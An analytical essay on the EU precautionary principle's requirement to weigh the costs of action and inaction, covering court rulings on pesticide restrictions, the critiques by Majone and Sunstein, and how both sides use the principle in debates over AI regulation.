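# The costs of action and inaction in the EU precautionary principle, and their use in arguments over AI regulation

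## What the Commission's 2000 Communication requires, and how courts apply it

The precautionary principle, a general principle of EU law, allows public authorities to act against a possible serious harm before scientists have established it. Regulators have relied on it, or on the reasoning behind it, to restrict pesticides, remove antibiotics from animal feed and, during the BSE ("mad cow") crisis of the 1990s, stop exports of British beef.

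Acting early has costs too, since a ban can deprive people of a product that would have turned out to be harmless. The EU's main guidance on weighing such costs is the *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), which sets out how the European Commission, the EU's executive, applies the principle. Section 6.3.4 calls for a comparison of the benefits and costs of action and of lack of action (the "examination requirement"). Both opponents and supporters of precautionary rules for artificial intelligence rely on this comparison.

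### Where the requirement comes from

The comparison between the costs of action and inaction predates the Communication. Article 174 of the EC Treaty (now Article 191 TFEU), on environmental policy, named the precautionary principle without defining it and required the Community to take account of "the potential benefits and costs of action or lack of action". The Commission adopted that phrase almost word for word and applied it to human, animal and plant health as well as the environment.

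The best-known wording of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under its Principle 15, where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, states may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. This is the weak version of the principle. It rules out one excuse for waiting but doesn't oblige anyone to act, and it covers only cost-effective measures. The strong version restricts an activity until its proponent shows that it is safe. Uncertainty then counts against the activity, and the cost of the restriction is not considered.

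The Communication's general guidance stays close to the Rio Declaration, but EU law on drugs, pesticides and food additives requires approval before sale. It treats these substances as hazardous until proven otherwise and makes the producer responsible for the scientific work. The Commission called this one way of applying the precautionary principle and declined to make it a general rule. Where the law does not require prior approval, officials should decide case by case whether to put the burden of proof on the producer.

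EU politics and trade disputes both influenced the timing of the Communication. In April 1999 the Council, which represents the member governments, urged the Commission to be "even more determined to be guided by the precautionary principle" and to write clear guidelines for it. Meanwhile the EU had been defending its restrictions on hormone-treated meat at the World Trade Organization. WTO rules on food safety let a member act provisionally on insufficient evidence, but only if it keeps looking for better evidence and reviews the measure within a reasonable time. The Commission conceded that the principle could in some cases serve as a "justification for disguised protectionism", and listed preventing this among its aims. A duty to examine costs presumably reassured trading partners, who feared that the EU would act on a pretext, more than it reassured consumers, who feared that the EU would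 act too late.

### From scientific evaluation to measure

The procedure starts with a scientific evaluation. Experts identify the hazard, describe how severe its effects are and (where they can) how these vary with dose, estimate who is exposed to it, and combine the results into an estimate of the risk. The evaluation should be as complete as the data allow, and experts should state their uncertainty at each stage. The precautionary principle becomes relevant only if they have found potentially negative effects and still cannot determine the risk with sufficient certainty. A view that only a minority of scientists hold can count if that minority is reputable.

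The next step is to decide whether to act at all. This decision, which the European Commission calls "eminently political", depends on how much risk the affected society will accept. Doing nothing is permissible, as is funding research or warning the public.

If the authorities do decide on a measure, it has to meet five principles, none of them special to precaution:

- Proportionality: the measure must fit the chosen level of protection and must not aim at zero risk. Officials should consider less restrictive alternatives, though a total ban is sometimes the only possible response.
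- Non-discrimination: comparable situations get the same treatment unless there are objective grounds for a difference.
- Consistency: the measure should resemble those already in force in similar fields where the data are complete.
- Examination of the benefits and costs of action and lack of action.
- Examination of scientific developments: the measure stays while the data remain inconclusive and the risk too high, and officials revise it as knowledge grows. No fixed expiry date is necessary.

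The order of these steps matters because the consequences of inaction come in before those of action. Section 6.2, on what triggers precaution, says that decision-makers should consider the potential consequences of inaction and may use them as a trigger. It has no equivalent provision for the consequences of action, which come in at section 6.3.4, after the authorities have found the risk unacceptable. The EU's official summary, EUR-Lex's *The precautionary principle*, makes the same distinction. It lists evaluating the consequences of inaction as one of three principles specific to precaution, and places comparing the consequences of action and inaction under the general rules of risk management.

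So a regulator who follows the text in order considers the cost of inaction twice and the cost of action once. How much this biases the result is debatable. Officials can still decide to do nothing, and section 6.3.4 ends by saying that the measures "presuppose" the examination, which suggests that officials should reconsider whether to act if the result is bad enough. But the Commission did not say this explicitly. In practice, cost seems more likely to change which measure officials choose (a restriction instead of a ban, say) than whether they adopt one.

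### The wording of section 6.3.4

The Communication's core sentence requires officials to compare the "most likely" good and bad effects of acting with those of doing nothing. Inaction is therefore treated as an option with its own consequences. The phrase "most likely" is odd because the principle applies when nobody can state the probabilities with confidence, and the political scientist Giandomenico Majone has objected to the wording.

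The comparison covers the "overall cost to the Community" in the short and long term, so a firm's losses count as part of a total. Read literally, the phrase excludes costs to exporters in countries outside the Community, which is surprising because the Commission wrote the text partly with the WTO in mind. By long-term costs, the Commission had in mind harms that appear ten or twenty years after exposure, or in later generations, and that people can prevent only at the time of exposure.

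The Communication also requires a measure to produce "an overall advantage as regards reducing risks to an acceptable level", and politicians set that level. An economist would instead check whether total benefits exceed total costs. A measure whose costs exceed its benefits could therefore still meet the Communication's requirement.

Officials should include an economic cost-benefit analysis in their examination of the costs of action and inaction "where this is appropriate and possible", but they may not limit the examination to it. They may also have to consider how well the options work and whether the public will accept them. The Commission added that a society may be willing to pay more to protect an interest that it prioritises, such as health or the environment.

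Finally, public health requirements should "undoubtedly be given greater weight" than economic considerations. The Commission took these words from a June 1999 order by the President of the Court of First Instance (the General Court's name until 2009) in a case about a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed. The Communication's own summary goes further and says that health "takes precedence". Under greater weight, a small enough health gain can still lose to a large enough economic cost, but if precedence means that health always wins, there is little left to compare. EU courts have since settled on the language of precedence and extended it to safety and the environment, citing judgments such as *Artegodan* (2002), on the withdrawal of slimming drugs from the market. The fipronil case shows that they don't take precedence to mean that these interests always prevail over economic ones.

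### Fipronil

In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99, 2002), the Court of First Instance upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. One of Pfizer's complaints concerned cost-benefit analysis. The court treated such analysis as a particular expression of proportionality, the rule of EU law that a measure must not go further than its aim requires. It therefore treated the complaint as a claim that the ban was excessive, a question on which the EU institutions have wide discretion.

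In August 2013 the Commission restricted the insecticide fipronil because of the danger to bees. It allowed fipronil only on greenhouse crops and on the seeds of a few vegetables that are harvested before flowering, and it ordered member states to amend or withdraw their authorisations. BASF, which makes fipronil, sued (T-584/13), and on 17 May 2018 the General Court annulled both the restriction and the order. According to *The General Court confirms the validity of the restrictions* (2018), the court's press release on that day's two pesticide judgments, the Commission had acted without first assessing how action and inaction would each affect the various interests at stake. The court called this missing step an "impact assessment", which here means the comparison in section 6.3.4 of the Communication, and not necessarily the formal report that the Commission writes before it proposes a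 law.

The ruling is important because the court held that the Commission had breached the precautionary principle itself by omitting the assessment. On that view, the comparison is part of precaution, and a regulator who restricts a product without examining the restriction's effects has not applied the principle properly. This also partly answers the question about precedence. The environment ranks above economic interests, but the court still struck down restrictions that protected bees because the Commission had not examined their drawbacks.

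The court left one part of the Commission's measure in place, a ban from March 2014 on the sale and use of most seeds treated with fipronil. It did not rule on the merits of that ban, because BASF doesn't sell treated seeds and so had no direct concern that would give it the right to challenge the ban. BASF's victory also came too late to make much difference on farms. Agri-Pulse's *European court backs neonicotinoid restrictions* reported that the company had already decided not to renew fipronil's registration as a seed treatment.

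### How much examination is enough

On the same day, the General Court dismissed actions by Bayer and Syngenta against similar restrictions on three neonicotinoids, another group of insecticides. These restrictions ended all non-professional use and most uses on around 100 crops, including maize, rapeseed and sunflowers. The companies argued, as BASF had successfully, that the Commission had not carried out the examination in section 6.3.4. The court rejected this argument for reasons given in the full judgment (T-429/13 and T-451/13), available on the legal database BAILII.

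The court noted that section 6.3.4 specifies neither the format nor the scope of the examination. The authority does not have to write a formal report or calculate the costs precisely. A precise calculation will mostly be impossible, because a regulator who knew all the consequences would not need the precautionary principle. It is enough that the authority "has in fact acquainted itself with the effects", positive and negative, economic and otherwise, and has taken them into account, so the economic part of the examination can be quite limited.

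The evidence that satisfied the court was thin. The main item was an internal note of 21 January 2013 to the responsible Commissioner. An annex to it mentioned the main results of the Humboldt study, which the companies had commissioned, on a ban's effects on the economy, jobs and the environment. The annex also said that the Commission had no complete overview of the alternative products available to farmers. The court added that member states could grant emergency exemptions of up to 120 days, and that Germany, France, Italy and Slovenia had suspended some uses for years without reporting harm to productivity or the environment.

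Syngenta replied that "if one does not look one will not find". This is a fair point about the evidence, since the Commission had not done its own investigation. The court answered that the Commission had discussed the plan with the member states repeatedly between January and April 2013, and could take their silence to mean that the effects were absent or insignificant. This may be a workable legal standard, but it is a weak way to find out what a restriction costs.

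Evidence of harm has to meet a higher standard than evidence of cost, which faces no comparable test. The Bayer judgment requires a scientific assessment by experts, using the best available data, and, following *Pfizer*, rules out measures based on a purely hypothetical risk. A producer who wants a substance approved must prove that it meets the criteria. When the Commission reopens an existing approval, the Commission bears the burden of proof and needs "solid and convincing evidence" that raises reasonable doubts. That test comes from *Artegodan*, where the court also said that letting reasonable doubt justify precaution does not reverse the burden of proof.

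Bozzini and Stokes (2018), in *Court Upholds Restrictions on Neonicotinoids*, point out that in its 2017 *Better Regulation Toolbox*, a manual for its own staff, the Commission calls for a proportionate impact assessment for every decision that invokes the precautionary principle. The Commission apparently reads the Communication as requiring a formal assessment, whereas the court accepted a general balancing of the issues.

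Bayer appealed, arguing that the General Court had made the obligation meaningless by accepting a four-bullet summary of an industry study. The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, disagreed in *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021). It held that the Commission has discretion over the scope and form of the examination. It also rejected Bayer's claim that the General Court had only required the Commission to be acquainted with the effects, since the Commission had compared action with inaction.

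The judges did not decide whether the pesticide regulation imposes an independent duty to compare a measure's positive and negative effects. They observed that the regulation prescribes only the risk assessment, described the comparison as something the Commission "decides also to carry out", and added that Bayer would lose even if the duty existed. In the fipronil case, however, BASF won because the Commission had not made the comparison. The two judgments may be compatible, because the regulation incorporates proportionality. Under that principle, the negative consequences of a measure must not be disproportionate to its aims, and it is hard to see how an authority could respect that rule without having looked at the consequences. Still, a company in BASF's position today could not be sure of winning.

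A more recent case, the General Court of the European Union's *Aurelia Stiftung v European Commission* (2025), left open how to balance the interests. The Commission had extended the approval of the weedkiller glyphosate by a year because the renewal procedure was running late. Aurelia Stiftung, a Berlin association that works to protect bees, objected to the extension. Two of its five pleas alleged a breach of the precautionary principle and an incorrect balancing of interests. The court did not examine those two pleas, and annulled the Commission's decision solely on another. The law allows an extension only if the delay is beyond the control of the company seeking renewal, and the Commission had not concretely examined that company's part in the delay.

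The judges wrote that the condition about delay expresses a balance of interests that the legislature had already struck. In their view, reading the condition in the company's favour would upset that balance and conflict with the precedence of health and the environment over economic considerations. Because the court used that precedence to help interpret a rule, the case is no authority on how to weigh the costs of acting against those of not acting.

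### Guidance, and laws that Parliament passes

The Communication is not law; the European Commission wrote that its guidelines are only general guidance and "in no way" modify the Treaty or EU legislation. In the Bayer case, the General Court did assess the Commission's conduct against section 6.3.4 of the Communication, but a measure's legality depends on whether it complies with the Treaty, legislation and general principles such as precaution and proportionality.

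It also matters who adopted the measure. The Commission adopted the fipronil and neonicotinoid restrictions under powers that a pesticide law had given it. When the Commission assesses complex facts, courts look only for manifest errors. Because their review of substance is limited, they are stricter about procedure, and require the Commission to examine all the relevant elements carefully and impartially and to give reasons. BASF won because of a procedural omission, and didn't have to show that the restrictions were a mistake.

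The EU courts review laws adopted by the European Parliament and the Council less strictly. The leading example is *Blaise* (C-616/17, 2019). Defendants in a criminal trial in Foix, France, challenged the pesticide regulation itself, and the local court asked the Court of Justice whether four features of the regulation's risk assessment were compatible with the precautionary principle (*Fact or Fiction*, 2020). The Court of Justice looked for a manifest error by the legislature and found none. Leonelli (2021), in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, concludes that the court may strike down a law for breach of the principle where it has robust legal grounds, but prefers to leave procedural arrangements and the scope of risk assessment to the legislator. She writes about laws that critics find too lax, but the court shows much the same deference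 when a company challenges a law as too strict. In *Afton Chemical* (C-343/09, 2010), about limits on a metallic fuel additive, it held that the Commission's impact assessment does not bind Parliament or the Council.

Even under this lighter review, the court annulled an EU support scheme for cotton in 2006 because the Council could not show that it had taken growers' labour costs into account. But a company challenging the AI Act, which Parliament and the Council adopted after a Commission impact assessment, would have a harder case to make than BASF had.

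## Majone's and Sunstein's case that precaution undercounts the costs of acting

Majone and the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argue that the precautionary principle leads regulators to count the dangers of a product more fully than the costs of restricting it. Majone's *What Price Safety?* (2002) makes this argument against the Communication itself. Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) makes it mainly against the strong version of the principle and is less critical of the Commission.

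### Whether the requirement constrains officials

Majone thinks officials can always satisfy the Commission's requirement to examine the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. The Commission lets them consider whether the public will accept an option, but doesn't say who decides what the public accepts. Majone concludes that officials can adjust the standard to justify any measure.

Later case law partly supports him. The fipronil and neonicotinoid judgments require officials to consider the costs, but put few limits on what they may conclude from them.

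Environmental groups had feared the opposite. In January 2000, about a week before the Communication came out, the European Environmental Bureau, a network of environmental organisations, urged the Commission not to let financial considerations restrain precaution (Agence Europe, 2000, *In a memorandum, the EEB sets out its concept of "precautionary principle"*). Both complaints could be right, because a comparison loose enough to justify any ban could probably justify inaction too.

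Majone also objects that the Communication ignores opportunity cost. Money and staff used to control a small, poorly understood risk are no longer available for large, well-known ones. Even if the "overall cost to the Community" includes opportunity cost, officials examine one measure at a time. Each of ten measures could look acceptable on its own while together they use up a budget that would have saved more lives elsewhere. The Communication does require consistency with measures in similar fields, but officials can meet that requirement without asking where the money would do the most good.

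Majone's main conceptual objection is that precaution has no natural stopping point. Regulators must extrapolate from the high doses that harm laboratory animals to the low doses that people encounter. The same data can fit a model with a safe threshold and a model in which every dose does some harm. Supporters of precaution recommend the more cautious model, but there is usually a still more cautious one. Regulators could also base the limit on the most sensitive species, strain, or even individual animal. Majone thinks it is hard to be consistently cautious without ending up with a limit of zero. The Communication says that measures must not aim at zero risk, so under it precaution stops at the level of protection that politicians have chosen.

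### Expected loss and the minimax rule

Majone's formal argument compares two rules for making decisions. Expected loss is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability, and the first rule is to choose the option with the smallest expected loss. The minimax rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, ignoring probabilities. His example has two options, A1 and A2, and the losses could be extra deaths from a toxic substance:

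| Option | Loss if the harmful event happens (probability p) | Loss if it doesn't | Worst loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10p |
| A2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Under minimax, a regulator compares the worst losses, 10 for A1 and 1 for A2, and always chooses A2. Under the expected-loss rule, the regulator chooses A2 only if 10p is greater than 1, meaning the harmful event is more than 10% likely. If the probability is 1%, A1 has an expected loss of 0.1, and A2's is ten times higher. Majone then reduces the worst loss under A1 from 10 to 1.1. A2 is still the minimax choice, although A1 now has the lower expected loss unless the harmful event is more than about 91% likely.

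The arithmetic is correct, but the Commission never adopted minimax. It asks for a scientific evaluation and a proportionate response, and a regulator who cared only about the worst case would need neither. Majone claims only that precaution resembles minimax in drawing attention to particular bad events instead of the whole range of possibilities. The Communication gives this some support, since it allows the consequences of inaction to trigger a measure before anyone has considered the consequences of action.

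As evidence, he cites the Commission's instruction to compare the "most likely" consequences of action and inaction. He objects that consistent decisions require looking at all the consequences, and that nobody who is truly ignorant of the probabilities can say which consequences are most likely. Both points seem right, but he presents the phrase as an example of regulators focusing on worst cases. Read literally, it would instead make them ignore unlikely disasters. Suppose that the harmful event in the table has a probability of 1 in 5. The most likely result of A1 is then no loss, so a regulator who compared only the most likely results would choose A1, even though its expected loss is 2, twice that of A2.

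A defender of minimax could say it is meant for cases where the probabilities are unknown. The economist Frank Knight called such cases uncertainty and distinguished them from risk, where the probabilities are known. Majone rejects the distinction. He argues that if we have no idea which of several events will happen, we have to treat them as equally likely, which gives us probabilities.

This is the weakest step in his argument, because the answer depends on how we list the events. If we list two events, harm and no harm, each has a probability of 1/2. A1 has an expected loss of 5, and the regulator should choose A2, just as under minimax. If we instead list ten ways for things to go well and one way for them to go badly, without changing anything of substance, the probability of harm falls to 1/11, the expected loss of A1 falls to about 0.91, and the regulator should choose A1. Sunstein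 also disagrees with Majone here, and argues in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024) that people sometimes can't assign probabilities to the outcomes they imagine.

Majone is more convincing when he says that regulators are rarely in either position. They usually know something, and he thinks they should use all of it, weighted by its reliability, instead of switching to a different logic whenever the evidence falls below some standard.

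### The aflatoxin limits

Majone's main example of an undercounted cost concerns aflatoxins, cancer-causing substances that fungi produce in peanuts, cereals and other crops. In the late 1990s the Commission proposed aflatoxin limits much stricter than the international standard. The World Bank economists Otsuki, Wilson and Sewadeh used trade data from 1989 to 1998 to estimate the effect on nine African countries. They predicted that the new limits would cut African exports of cereals, dried fruits and nuts to the EU by 64%, or about $700 million a year, compared with exports under the international standard.

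The health benefit was tiny. For aflatoxin B1, the most toxic of the group, Majone compares the EU limit of 2 parts per billion with the international guideline of 9. Experts advising the UN's food and health agencies estimated that the stricter limit would prevent 1.4 deaths from liver cancer per billion people, or less than one death a year in the EU. About 33,000 people in the EU died of liver cancer each year. On these figures, African exporters would lose more than $700 million in sales for each death prevented. The Commission's examination could leave out this loss because it covers only costs to the Community.

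But the estimated trade loss was a forecast, and later evidence casts doubt on it. In 2002 the EU replaced national limits on aflatoxin B1 in groundnuts (peanuts), which had ranged from 1 to 25 parts per billion, with a single limit of 2. In *Aflatoxin Redux*, Xiong and Beghin (2010) studied exports of groundnut products from the same number of African countries to 14 European ones between 1989 and 2006, and found no significant effect of the limit in their main models.

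Xiong and Beghin also explained why their result differed from that of the World Bank team, which published a related study of groundnuts in 2001. That team had each country's limit for only one year and assumed that it applied throughout the period, so they couldn't separate the effect of a strict limit from anything else that made a country import less. When Xiong and Beghin also left out these differences between importing countries, they got a similar result, with a 10% stricter limit going with nearly 10% fewer exports of edible groundnuts and groundnut oil. The effect disappeared when they accounted for the differences. The earlier study also dropped every case in which two countries didn't trade, and such cases make up 88% of the records for edible groundnuts.

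The amount African countries produced for export did matter. Xiong and Beghin suggest that problems with production and transport held exports back before the EU limit could, or that European demand for safer nuts offset the cost of meeting the limit. One of their methods showed that stricter limits caused a large loss for groundnut oil but increased exports of edible groundnuts, and they considered its results too extreme to be plausible. The published version, *Does European aflatoxin regulation hurt groundnut exporters from Africa?* (Xiong and Beghin, 2012), reports no evidence of a significant negative effect.

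This doesn't directly refute the 64% figure, which also covers cereals and dried fruits. But the two World Bank estimates rest on similar data, so the same flaw may affect both. *Aflatoxin Control in Groundnut Value Chain in Sub-Saharan Africa* (2016) still gives the older estimate of about $670 million in annual losses, despite the criticism. Majone's point that the Commission needn't count foreigners' losses holds whatever the size of those losses. But the example is weak evidence that precaution has enormous hidden costs, and the critics may have overcounted them.

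### Sunstein's paralysis argument

Sunstein reads the strong version of the principle as demanding regulation of any possible danger to people or nature, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He objects that the principle gives no guidance. Regulation creates risks too, so a principle that forbids creating risks forbids regulation, inaction and everything in between. The simplest objection is that a society that followed this rule would soon be poor, but he thinks this overlooks that poverty is also a danger, which the principle would seem to require precautions against.

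Some of these risks come from losing a benefit. Lengthy testing protects patients from dangerous new drugs, but other patients die waiting for drugs that work. Ground-level ozone damages health, but there is also evidence that it reduces skin cancer and cataracts. Other risks come from whatever replaces the restricted product. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal, and the substitutes for asbestos can also cause cancer.

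The comparison can be hard even for a familiar poison, such as arsenic in American drinking water. A stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and saved between five and about 110 lives. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the cost would force some water companies to close, and that their customers would then dig private wells with even more arsenic in them.

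Sunstein cites evidence that some substances that are toxic at high doses are beneficial at low ones. If so, a regulator who cautiously assumes that every dose does some harm, and therefore restricts even very low doses, could cause illness. This makes Majone's problem worse, because the regulator no longer knows whether a stricter limit is safer.

Sunstein argues that people find the principle useful because they notice only some of the risks. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so a new drug's side effects weigh more with them than the cures patients would miss without it. They tend to think that nature is benign and that danger comes from human intervention. They worry about risks that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and pay little attention to others, such as heat waves. When an outcome is frightening, they may ignore how improbable it is. They also overlook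 the side effects of regulation, a tendency he calls "system neglect".

Good evidence supports several of these biases in individuals, but it is less clear that they lead to too much regulation overall. A person who ignores heat waves, for example, wants too little protection from them. Sunstein himself mentions a survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until we are sure it is a problem. The biases explain why societies are cautious about some risks and careless about others, which is how he describes Europe and the United States.

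### The Commission's version, and other replies

The paralysis argument doesn't apply to the weak version, which Sunstein considers a truism, though a useful one against people who demand certainty before they act. He doesn't apply it to the Communication either, which he calls "generally quite sensible". He approves of its examination of costs and benefits, and even of its reference to public acceptability, which Majone attacks. Majone seems to be right on this point, and Sunstein's own account of the psychology of risk helps to explain why. If people overlook the side effects of bans, the public can find a ban acceptable because it hasn't noticed the harm the ban does.

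Sunstein objects to the statement that health takes precedence over economic considerations. A very slight improvement in health wouldn't justify an enormous expense, and large expenses can themselves damage health.

Some philosophers defend more demanding versions of the principle. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2014), Steel responds to the charge that the principle is either vacuous or irrational, depending on its interpretation. In his account, each version of the principle specifies a kind of harm, how much evidence of that harm it requires, and a recommended precaution. Each version must also pass two tests. Under the consistency test, a version may not recommend a precaution that it also recommends against. Under the efficiency test, regulators should choose the least costly of the remaining precautions.

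A version of the precautionary principle that recommends banning any technology for which there is some evidence of a possible catastrophe would ban nuclear power. But if the country would burn coal instead, the same version would also count against the ban, because coal contributes to climate change. The version therefore fails the consistency test, and regulators have to demand stronger evidence or choose another precaution, such as stricter safety rules for reactors. The test answers the charge of paralysis by making regulators look at the side effects of their own measures, which is most of what Sunstein wanted. Economic costs get less attention, since they matter only in choosing between precautions that have already passed the consistency test.

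Few people think that we should give up every ordinary benefit to avoid the smallest chance of a catastrophe. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* notes that most defenders of the principle, including Steel, therefore allow some trade-offs between the two. The paper proves that it is hard to combine such trade-offs with a precautionary decision rule without giving up conditions that many people regard as requirements of rationality. A defender can reject some of those conditions, but then has to explain which ones and why.

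The legal scholar Noah Sachs defends the strong version of the principle as a default in favour of regulating a risky product unless its maker shows that it is safe enough. Drug approval already works roughly like this. Drug regulators are not paralysed, because the law requires them to examine the risks of the drug and puts much less weight on the risk to patients who have to wait for it. Sachs shows that the strong version is workable, but he doesn't answer Sunstein's objection that regulators can follow it only by leaving some risks out.

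### The exception for catastrophes

Both critics make an exception for the worst cases. Majone accepts that nobody can calculate expected loss when a possible loss has no upper limit. His example is serious and irreversible damage, but irreversible losses can be limited. Deaths are irreversible, and he counts them in ordinary numbers in his own table. In his conclusion, he also allows precaution where scientists know too little about causes to reach a consensus. That describes many of the situations for which the Commission wrote the Communication, so his exception may be much larger than the "limited role" he intends.

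Sunstein developed his exception over several books and articles. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), he proposes replacing the precautionary principle with close attention to costs and benefits, policies that steer people towards better choices without removing their freedom to choose, and a narrow Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which people can't assign probabilities. For these risks, he recommends maximin, which is minimax with outcomes stated as gains, in the chapter *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle*. He argues that regulators should identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them, and gives global warming as a possible case.

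Sunstein has kept the exception for maximin narrow. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls the rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, because it will probably make people worse off, but finds it attractive under four conditions. One is that the worst cases are very bad and not improbable, though ordinary cost-benefit analysis might then lead to the same decision. In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), he argues that maximin may be necessary when officials lack important information and the worst case is too disastrous to contemplate.

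Officials would find it hard to tell when the exception applies. They would have to decide that a risk is catastrophic and that they can't estimate its probability, and people who disagree about a new technology usually disagree about these two things. Maximin also doesn't automatically favour restriction. If a ban could itself lead to a catastrophe, for instance by delaying a vaccine during a pandemic, officials would have to compare the worst cases on both sides. Sunstein doesn't claim to have solved the problem. In a note on the first page of his 2024 essay, he described its closing paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

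### How often precaution turns out to be mistaken

The critics' case would be stronger if regulators had often restricted things that turned out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner looked for such cases in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a chapter in a European Environment Agency report. For an earlier volume, the editors had asked industry representatives for examples but received none they considered suitable. Hansen and Tickner searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and compiled 88 alleged false alarms.

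They judged only four to be genuine. One was a 1977 decision to require labels on saccharin, an artificial sweetener, because American officials believed it caused cancer in humans. Another was American regulators' reluctance to allow food irradiation, which kills germs. The other two were not restrictions. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture had farmers plant more corn in case a crop disease returned, and in 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came. The vaccination programme had a budget of $135 million, reached about 40 million people and led to some deaths.

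About a third of the other cases involved real risks, such as acid rain. The evidence was still unsettled in another third, including the long-term use of mobile phones. This is a serious problem for the critics, because many of the cases came from their own books, and they had presumably chosen the examples they found most convincing.

But the result depends heavily on the definition. A case counted as a false alarm only if a government had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later had "high confidence" that the risk did not exist. Hansen and Tickner therefore left out every case where scientists remained unsure, even if the measure was costly. They also left out cases where reducing one risk would have increased another, the cases that most concern Sunstein. They excluded the scare over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine because no government had restricted the vaccine, even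 though vaccination rates in Britain fell.

They conclude that fear of false alarms is "misplaced" and that such cases are rare compared with those in which governments acted too late. The study can't establish that, because it has no way to count innovations that never appeared. If a company abandons a drug at the planning stage because approval would cost too much, there may be no ban to review, and scientists will never gather the evidence that would show the drug to be safe. That evidence will also be missing for a product that regulators ban early and nobody studies again.

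## How both sides of the AI debate use the comparison

Majone, Sunstein and their opponents mostly discuss chemicals, food and medicines. The European Commission wrote its 2000 Communication about risks to the environment and to human, animal and plant health. Anyone who wants to use the Communication in an argument about AI first has to show that it covers the harms AI might do.

### Whether the principle covers AI

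In *Artegodan*, the Court of First Instance noted that the Treaty mentions the precautionary principle only under environmental policy, but held that it protects health, consumer safety and the environment in everything the Community does. A loss of control over an AI system, meaning that people can no longer correct it or shut it down, would fit that scope if it killed people. Discrimination fits badly, because a hiring program that rejects women for being women violates a fundamental right, and the court gave only health, safety and the environment precedence over economic interests.

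The legal case for precaution is therefore stronger for extinction, the harm with the least direct evidence, than for discrimination. But rules against discrimination also depend less on the principle. Researchers can test whether a hiring program treats equally qualified men and women differently, so legislators can act on the results instead of acting under scientific uncertainty.

The European Parliament's February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics proposed a voluntary code of conduct, under which researchers would follow the precautionary principle and anticipate the safety effects of their work. The AI Act doesn't name the principle, but the code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission published in 2025, names it in relation to large-scale risks that nobody can yet fully assess.

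*The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, traces the EU AI Act back to the precautionary principle through the EU's product safety and environmental laws. This history is plausible, since the Act makes companies check high-risk systems before they sell them, but it doesn't show that the European Commission's Communication on the precautionary principle governs the Act.

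The answer probably affects how much weight an AI harm gets. Officials must consider costs either way, because proportionality applies to every EU measure, including one against discrimination.

### The case against precautionary AI rules

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, published an early version of this case in a 2019 report by Daniel Castro and Michael McLaughlin. Castro's central claim is that "speculative concerns" should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI. The report lists ten ways precaution does damage, and most follow from the first, that it makes AI slower and more expensive to develop. If so, there will be less innovation, higher prices, fewer options for consumers and slower growth. Castro and McLaughlin also warn that countries competing with China for influence would lose ground on national security.

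They don't oppose all rules. They recommend making companies accountable for their algorithms, dealing with concerns sector by sector and holding AI to the same standard of performance as people. Under that last rule, a self-driving car that killed some people, but fewer than human drivers do, would pass. A regulator who demanded proof of safety might reject it and leave more people to die in ordinary cars.

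The legal scholar John McGinnis made a narrower argument about extinction in a 2022 handbook chapter. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes the chapter and tries to answer it. McGinnis thinks AI is certain to bring substantial benefits, but sees no consensus that it threatens our existence. He concludes that governments should postpone any regulation aimed at that threat until regulators know more. He also asks why supporters of the strong version of the precautionary principle discount the benefits of innovation more heavily than the risks.

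Business groups made similar arguments against a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the most powerful models to guard against mass casualties and other catastrophes. The Chamber of Progress called the threats "speculative fiction", and the California Chamber of Commerce said the penalties would make AI business in the state too risky. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

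In *How Europe outsourced its future to fear* (2025), an essay for the newsletter Exponential View, the technology policy consultant Brian Williamson applies the argument to Europe. He accepts that caution is sometimes right, as when an American official insisted on more data and so kept thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, off the US market. But he complains that Europe treats inaction as safe while the costs of inaction rise.

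He gives two European examples. Germany closed its nuclear power stations and largely replaced them with coal and gas. About 61% of its electricity came from zero-emission sources in 2024, and the figure would have been about 94% if the stations had stayed open, according to one industry analysis. A Swedish company developed a paint that keeps barnacles off ships and could save fuel, but the company is still waiting for EU approval sixteen years after applying. EU regulators evaluate each such substance without comparing it with the ones already in use.

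In both examples, officials failed to compare the costs of action and inaction. Williamson objects that Germany gave up nuclear power without rigorously evaluating the trade-offs, but section 6.3.4 of the Communication asks for that evaluation. His evidence therefore supports enforcing the Communication at least as well as it supports his conclusion that Europe should "jettison" the principle.

In his AI example, 38 million Indian farmers received monsoon forecasts up to 30 days ahead in 2025 and used them to decide what to plant and when. He concludes that failing to deploy AI "rapidly and widely" may do the greater harm. The forecasts are a real benefit, but they provide little evidence about the cost of European rules, since weather forecasting isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses.

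The Center for Data Innovation, part of ITIF, makes the more damaging criticism that neither member states nor members of the European Parliament systematically consider the Commission's impact assessments, so Parliament's members don't fully appreciate how their amendments affect innovation. If so, the Commission may compare costs carefully for a proposal that legislators then change without repeating the comparison. The courts are unlikely to fix this, because they have held that the assessments don't bind Parliament or the Council.

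### The innovation principle

From 2013, a group of companies now called the European Regulation and Innovation Forum promoted an "innovation principle" as a counterweight to precaution. Under this principle, whenever EU institutions consider a policy or regulation, they should fully assess and address its impact on innovation.

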